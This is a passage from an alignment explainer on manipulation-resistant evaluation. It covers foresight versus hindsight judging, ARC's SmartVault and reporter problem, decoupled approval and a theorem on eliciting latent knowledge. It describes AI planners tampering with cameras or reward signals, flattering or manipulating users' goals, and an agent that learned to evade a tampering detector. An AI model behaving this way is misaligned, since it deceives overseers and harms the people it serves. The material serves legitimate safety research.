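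Such a test would have to account for the simulator changing things that should stay the same. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked language models to act as shoppers and compared the results with a real experiment on 40 products. When they changed what the simulated shoppers saw, other features that the prompt had left open changed too, which sometimes produced implausible demand estimates. Specifying those features helped in one way but made them matter too much to the simulated shoppers. Telling the model how the experiment was designed worked better and improved the results for every model they tested.

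A simulated runner could have the same problem. If the message tells her she is doing wonderfully, the model may infer that she has been training well, even though the developer meant to change only the message. It is also hard to define what it means for the same simulated person to read a different message. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that comparing texts word by word is often inadequate, because an agent can perform the same action in many ways of wording it. They compare the meaning of actions instead. For the coach, this would mean preserving the woman's attitude to her goal, however she phrases it.

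A search would favour messages for which the simulator fails to keep the woman's state fixed, such as a subtle reassurance that lowers her goals despite the instructions. A trial with real runners would show that the odd phrase confuses people, but it would be much less useful for finding these errors. The closest real comparison is with runners who received the reassurance and kept their goals, but they may have done so because they didn't believe it.

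## Asking people outside the predicted future to judge it

Nobody can find a runner who has lived through a coaching plan and still has exactly the goals she would have had without it, but the coach can ask its real user before it sends her anything. It could describe what she would be doing and thinking two months later under each plan, and let her choose. This is foresight evaluation, in which someone the action has not affected judges a predicted outcome. The ratings the coach has maximised so far are hindsight evaluations, because they come from a woman who has already read the message.

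If she learns in advance that the reassurance would make her give up the ten kilometres, she gives the reassurance a 3, even though she is predicted to be content afterwards. People can also approve of changes in themselves. A pupil who likes only film music might be pleased to hear that a year of lessons would leave him loving string quartets, but path-specific scoring gives the teacher no credit for that change.

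*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), addresses manipulation by keeping the judge of a future separate from the people who live in it. Most of the paper concerns the related problem that a planner's predictions may leave out facts the judges need.

### A planner that guards a diamond

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery in three steps:

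1. For each candidate sequence of actions, a predictor generates the video that the vault's camera would record.
2. A model trained on people's ratings of such videos scores how good the predicted video looks.
3. The system carries out the sequence with the highest score.

The system learned from the ratings of people who are outside the predicted future, so it gains nothing by planning to change their minds. It can still gain by misleading them. Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, so the judges would approve.

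The predictor must somehow have represented the tampering to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, the reporter would help overseers rate proposed actions by giving them information that the system has and they don't.

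Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answers, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A human simulator instead predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. It is a user simulator serving as the reporter, and it would report that the fake diamond is real because a viewer would believe so.

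### What narrow elicitation leaves out

Christiano and colleagues aim only for "narrow elicitation," which means honest answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking and have a clear answer. The answers should reveal whether the people in a video are the original people, actors, or machines built to look like them, and whether a man who names the capital of France remembered it or has a tiny device in his brain that produced the answer.

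Narrow elicitation does not reveal manipulation that works for reasons people don't understand. For example, an advertisement might change someone's values through a psychological effect that nobody has noticed. The judge would see a person change their mind, as people often do, and a reporter that attributed the change to chance would meet the standard. The reporter may also give no warning when a clever speaker, in an ordinary conversation, talks someone into a position they would not really endorse.

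A more ambitious reporter would show people whether something they would disapprove of had influenced a decision. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they study could produce such a reporter, so they have to rely on the choice of judge to protect against manipulation.

### Judging before or after

This pseudocode shows the difference between the two kinds of evaluation:

```
# Foresight evaluation
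for each plan a:
    future = predict(a)
    score[a] = judge_today(future)

# Hindsight evaluation
for each plan a:
    future = predict(a)
    score[a] = judge_inside(future)

# Either way, carry out the plan with the highest score.
```

The function judge_inside returns the rating a person in the predicted future would give. A program can compute this rating before it acts, but the rating still comes from someone the plan may have changed. Most of the planners described so far use hindsight evaluation in this sense.

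Christiano and colleagues illustrate the danger with a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who cares only about increasing the number of paperclips. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He is delighted with the result, so hindsight evaluation favours showing him the advertisement, even though he would reject that future if he could see it today.

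Foresight evaluation relies on a person's present preferences, so it shares some problems with scoring every step by what the person wanted at the start. A committed conspiracy theorist would turn down futures in which he loses interest in the conspiracy. The would-be poet may do better, because he can see in advance how much he would dislike a poet's life and decide that his ambition isn't worth it.

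It also matters whether people judge the predicted result or the action itself. In MONA, the training method based on an overseer's approval, the overseer judges the action. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way has no reason to learn opaque strategies, because they earn no extra approval and probably take extra effort to carry out. The SmartVault planner will choose an opaque plan whenever the predicted video looks good. It can therefore find plans that no overseer would have thought of, but the people judging the results depend much more on the reporter.

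### Decoupled approval

Asking someone before every action is slow. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get a similar benefit when the judge responds later. It uses decoupled feedback, in which the judge evaluates something other than the action or outcome they are experiencing.

At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, *a*, and asks a person about the other, *k*. It then learns only from the answer about *k*. Suppose the person's true approval of *k* in situation *s* is δ(s, k), and the action *a* leads to a situation that adds an amount *c* to whatever feedback the program receives. The program observes

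δ(s, k) + c.

Because the program chose *k* independently of *a*, the added amount doesn't favour any particular *k*. Uesato and colleagues proved that the average update is then the same as if nothing had corrupted the feedback.

For example, suppose the runner's true approval is 6 for the honest plan and 3 for the reassurance, but reading the reassurance puts her in a good mood that adds 4 points to any rating she gives next. If the coach asks about the message it just sent, the reassurance gets 7 and the honest plan gets 6. If it sends each message half the time and independently chooses which one to ask about, both ratings rise by 2 on average, so the honest plan gets 8 and the reassurance gets 5.

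The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the program asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise approval of themselves in particular. The reassurance does this by persuading the woman that distances don't matter. Suppose that after reading it she would give the reassurance 8 and the honest plan 4, while after reading the honest plan she would give them 3 and 6. If the coach sends the reassurance with probability p, its average ratings are

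- reassurance: 3 + 5p
- honest plan: 6 − 2p.

The reassurance does better once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Training would make a mostly honest coach more honest and a mostly flattering one more flattering. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback as a number, so the agent can raise its score by pushing the blocks.

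| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

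Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard forms of reinforcement learning. The 6% in the last row is presumably accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval of single actions, and decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent, but the agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

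The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so its judgments were accurate and the agent could not influence them, only corrupt the record of them. This is good evidence that decoupling protects the record, but not that it would protect the judgments themselves. Nobody seems to have tested the method on people whose views the system could change. Judges may also find decoupled questions harder, because they have to imagine the consequences of an action the system did not take.

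A planner with a user simulator could decouple its feedback with little extra computation. It could simulate a conversation with one copy of the runner, then ask a second copy that has not read any of the coach's messages to judge the result. The planner could still exploit the second copy's errors.

### When judges defer to the people they are judging

Jonathan Uesato, the first author of the paper on decoupled approval, discussed a weakness of foresight evaluation in *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. People can easily tell that they wouldn't want to spend their lives making paperclips. But a realistic future with advanced AI might contain unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms, and a judge today might not be able to tell whether its inhabitants are happy because things went well or because something manipulated them. A judge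 who gave in to the temptation to rank futures by how happy their inhabitants seem would be relying on the inhabitants' own verdict, which would restore the incentive to manipulate them.

The same thing can happen through the information the judge receives. A judge who sees raw video of the predicted future can form an independent view, but one who sees a report written by someone in that future depends on what that person noticed and how they felt about it. In the extreme case, the predictor produces only that person's overall rating, so the judge can't add anything to it.

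Simulators based on language models are close to this extreme, because they usually produce the user's own words. A judge who reads only that the runner feels great and gives the coach an 8 cannot catch the false reassurance. The simulation also has to include what happened, for example that she has stopped training and no longer mentions the ten kilometres.

Uesato proposed making the judges better at understanding futures, perhaps by having AI systems divide hard questions into easier ones or argue opposing sides. Christiano agreed that people in 2022 could not judge realistic futures as a whole, but he doubted that they would need to. He compared foresight evaluation to the decisions people already make about what to do tomorrow. People would approve in advance the things they want to be influenced by, instead of checking each plan for manipulation.

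The runner's list of approved influences might include advice from her doctor, her sister and other runners, and the coach's suggestions about schedules but not its opinions about her goals. Christiano acknowledged that such a list may be hard to write, because people's views develop through social life, where others compete to influence them, sometimes with help from AI. The list also protects her less from the coach itself, because its remarks about schedules could still make her want to give up.

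### Averaging over futures that look equally good

Some influences are too subtle for anyone to approve or reject in advance. For these, Christiano and colleagues rely on subtle manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it. The man could have seen many advertisements other than the paperclip one, and beforehand he has no strong preference among them. Almost all of his possible future selves would think a life devoted to paperclips was a bad outcome, so the AI can give little weight to the one who disagrees, without knowing how the advertisement works or even that it is manipulative.

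Suppose 100 advertisements look equally good to him now, but one would turn him into a paperclip enthusiast. For each advertisement, the AI predicts how his future self would rate two ways of using his savings.

| Use of his savings | Rating by the enthusiast | Rating by each of the other 99 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a paperclip factory | 10 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Support his family | 2 | 7 | 6.95 |

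An AI that asks only his actual future self builds the factory if he has seen the paperclip advertisement, but an AI that uses the average supports his family whichever advertisement he saw. The second AI therefore gains almost nothing by showing him the paperclip advertisement.

With these ratings, the factory would win if at least 43 of the 100 advertisements produced enthusiasts. The method therefore works only if manipulation is rare among the options. If all 100 messages came from one flattering coach, the average would reflect the flattery. The rating scale also matters, because if the enthusiast could give the factory 1,000 points, his rating alone would raise its average to about 11 and decide the outcome.

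The man might also need protection from someone else's AI. The averaging then has to include advertisements the marketer could have made but didn't, which requires an AI about as good as the marketer at predicting the effects of advertisements. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI that can reason only in general terms about an adversary could still predict roughly what people would have concluded without the interference. They describe this as plausible but far from certain.

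### When most futures impair judgement

The average can also be wrong, as Christiano and colleagues show with an example. People are adapted to a particular mixture of gases at a particular pressure. Suppose slightly different air would gradually derange them, too slowly for an observer to notice. An AI considers 100 atmospheres that look equally good, but people think clearly in only five of them. The average then mostly reflects people deranged by the other 95, so the AI concludes that the clear-headed people are the exception.

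The method gives little weight to any unusual conclusion, whether it comes from manipulation or from rare conditions that people need in order to think well. Rare information can raise the same problem. If only one of 100 news services reports a drug's dangerous side effect, the future selves who don't know about it outweigh the one who does when their judgments are averaged.

Christiano and colleagues respond by treating the average as a presumption that a good argument can overturn. For the atmosphere, the argument is that ordinary air most resembles the conditions in which humans evolved. They do not favour an outcome merely because it would happen by default, since the default may include a skilled manipulator's advertisements. Their proposal therefore differs from methods that compare people with a natural baseline.

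An AI that is unsure which changes are safe could shield people from some of them or agree with other AI systems to make changes slowly. Christiano and colleagues think this is easier than defeating manipulation, because no adversary is looking for the most harmful atmosphere. It still requires judging which conditions are good for thinking. People have a long record to go by for air, but they have only recently begun to reason with the help of AI assistants.

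### Delegating to tomorrow's self

Someone today can't judge the distant future well, but a series of successors might come to understand it. Christiano and colleagues sketch a chain of delegation:

1. The AI predicts many possible versions of a person 24 hours from now, depending on what it does.
2. The person asks narrow questions about these versions and picks the one whose decisions they would trust most. A version who has eaten might beat one who missed a meal because the AI left a door unlocked.
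3. The chosen version picks the next one in the same way. The AI has to predict this choice, because the person making it doesn't exist yet.
4. After many such steps, the AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

Each judge evaluates futures other than the one they live in, so the AI gains nothing by making the people in a future easy to please. In his reply to Uesato, Christiano said he would not trust people in 2030 to say whether 2030 was going well. He would ask someone from 2029, provided someone from 2028 had already confirmed that 2029 was going well.

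Small mistakes can add up along the chain. If each daily choice has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful error that nobody later corrects, the chance of at least one such error in ten years is about 31%. Gradual change is another danger. A coach could lower the runner's goal by 100 metres a week, which each week's judge might consider trivial, and after 50 weeks she would be aiming for five kilometres instead of ten. Averaging over other plans might catch this, since most of them would not lower her goal.

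Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because everyone's future self depends on a long series of small decisions. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because picking the most appealing of many possible versions favours those whose faults are hard to see. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger and suggest that delegating to a range of versions may be better than delegating to a single favourite.

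The proposal also assumes that an AI can easily keep people safe while it gathers resources for them, that people are happy to let it wait while they work out what they want, and that both the AI and the people reason competently. The AI's main task in the meantime is to keep people's options open, so it does not have to predict in detail what they will want in the distant future.

Averaging and delegation both depend on reliable predictions of what people would conclude in futures that mostly never happen. A planner already makes such predictions for its own actions, but it is harder to predict what would have happened if a marketer or a future copy of the AI had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues expect that this problem could remain unsolved even if the reporter answered honestly. For short steps, a developer could partly check the predictions by randomly assigning groups of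 people to different messages, having every group judge the same outcomes, and comparing their average verdict with the simulated one.

### Whether the reporter's answers can be trusted

Foresight evaluation also depends on the reporter telling the judge what the video leaves out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about training a system to do this. The paper represents the world as a causal influence diagram in which some variables are latent, meaning the people asking the questions cannot observe them. An answer is honest if it gives the value the system itself considers most likely. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

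An evaluator's mistake is learnable if the system can tell from its inputs that the evaluator's likely answer differs from the likely truth. The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every system that performs optimally in training gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own. Such a system is an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator. The theorem holds for almost all environments with one decision and one score, provided that the best policy depends on the environment and that the system's answer affects nothing except its score. The second condition excludes answers that change the evaluator's mind.

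The impossibility theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It has two conditions:

- The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally on the training data, so that it could produce any of them.

Training may then produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares a system that aims to tell the truth with one that aims to match the evaluator's judgments. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every program in the training data as working or faulty, but would miss some carefully hidden faults. Both systems give the same answers in training, so the feedback cannot distinguish them. When a later program contains one of the faults the engineer would miss, only the truthful system reports it.

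Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the system makes no mistakes about what it directly observes. These assumptions make honesty easier to define. Without them, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be when a question uses a concept that the system lacks.

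The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty under its conditions, but it doesn't show how often training would produce an evaluation simulator. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. But the theorem needs the indifference condition, which a developer might avoid by favouring some systems over others that behave identically in training. Christiano and colleagues considered doing this by penalising slow or complicated reporters, but found ways each penalty might fail. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to provide feedback that doesn't depend on answers alone.

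If the reporter were an evaluation simulator, its answers would only match what the judge would have guessed from the video. The planner would still gain nothing by changing the judge's mind, but it would be rewarded for futures that merely look good.
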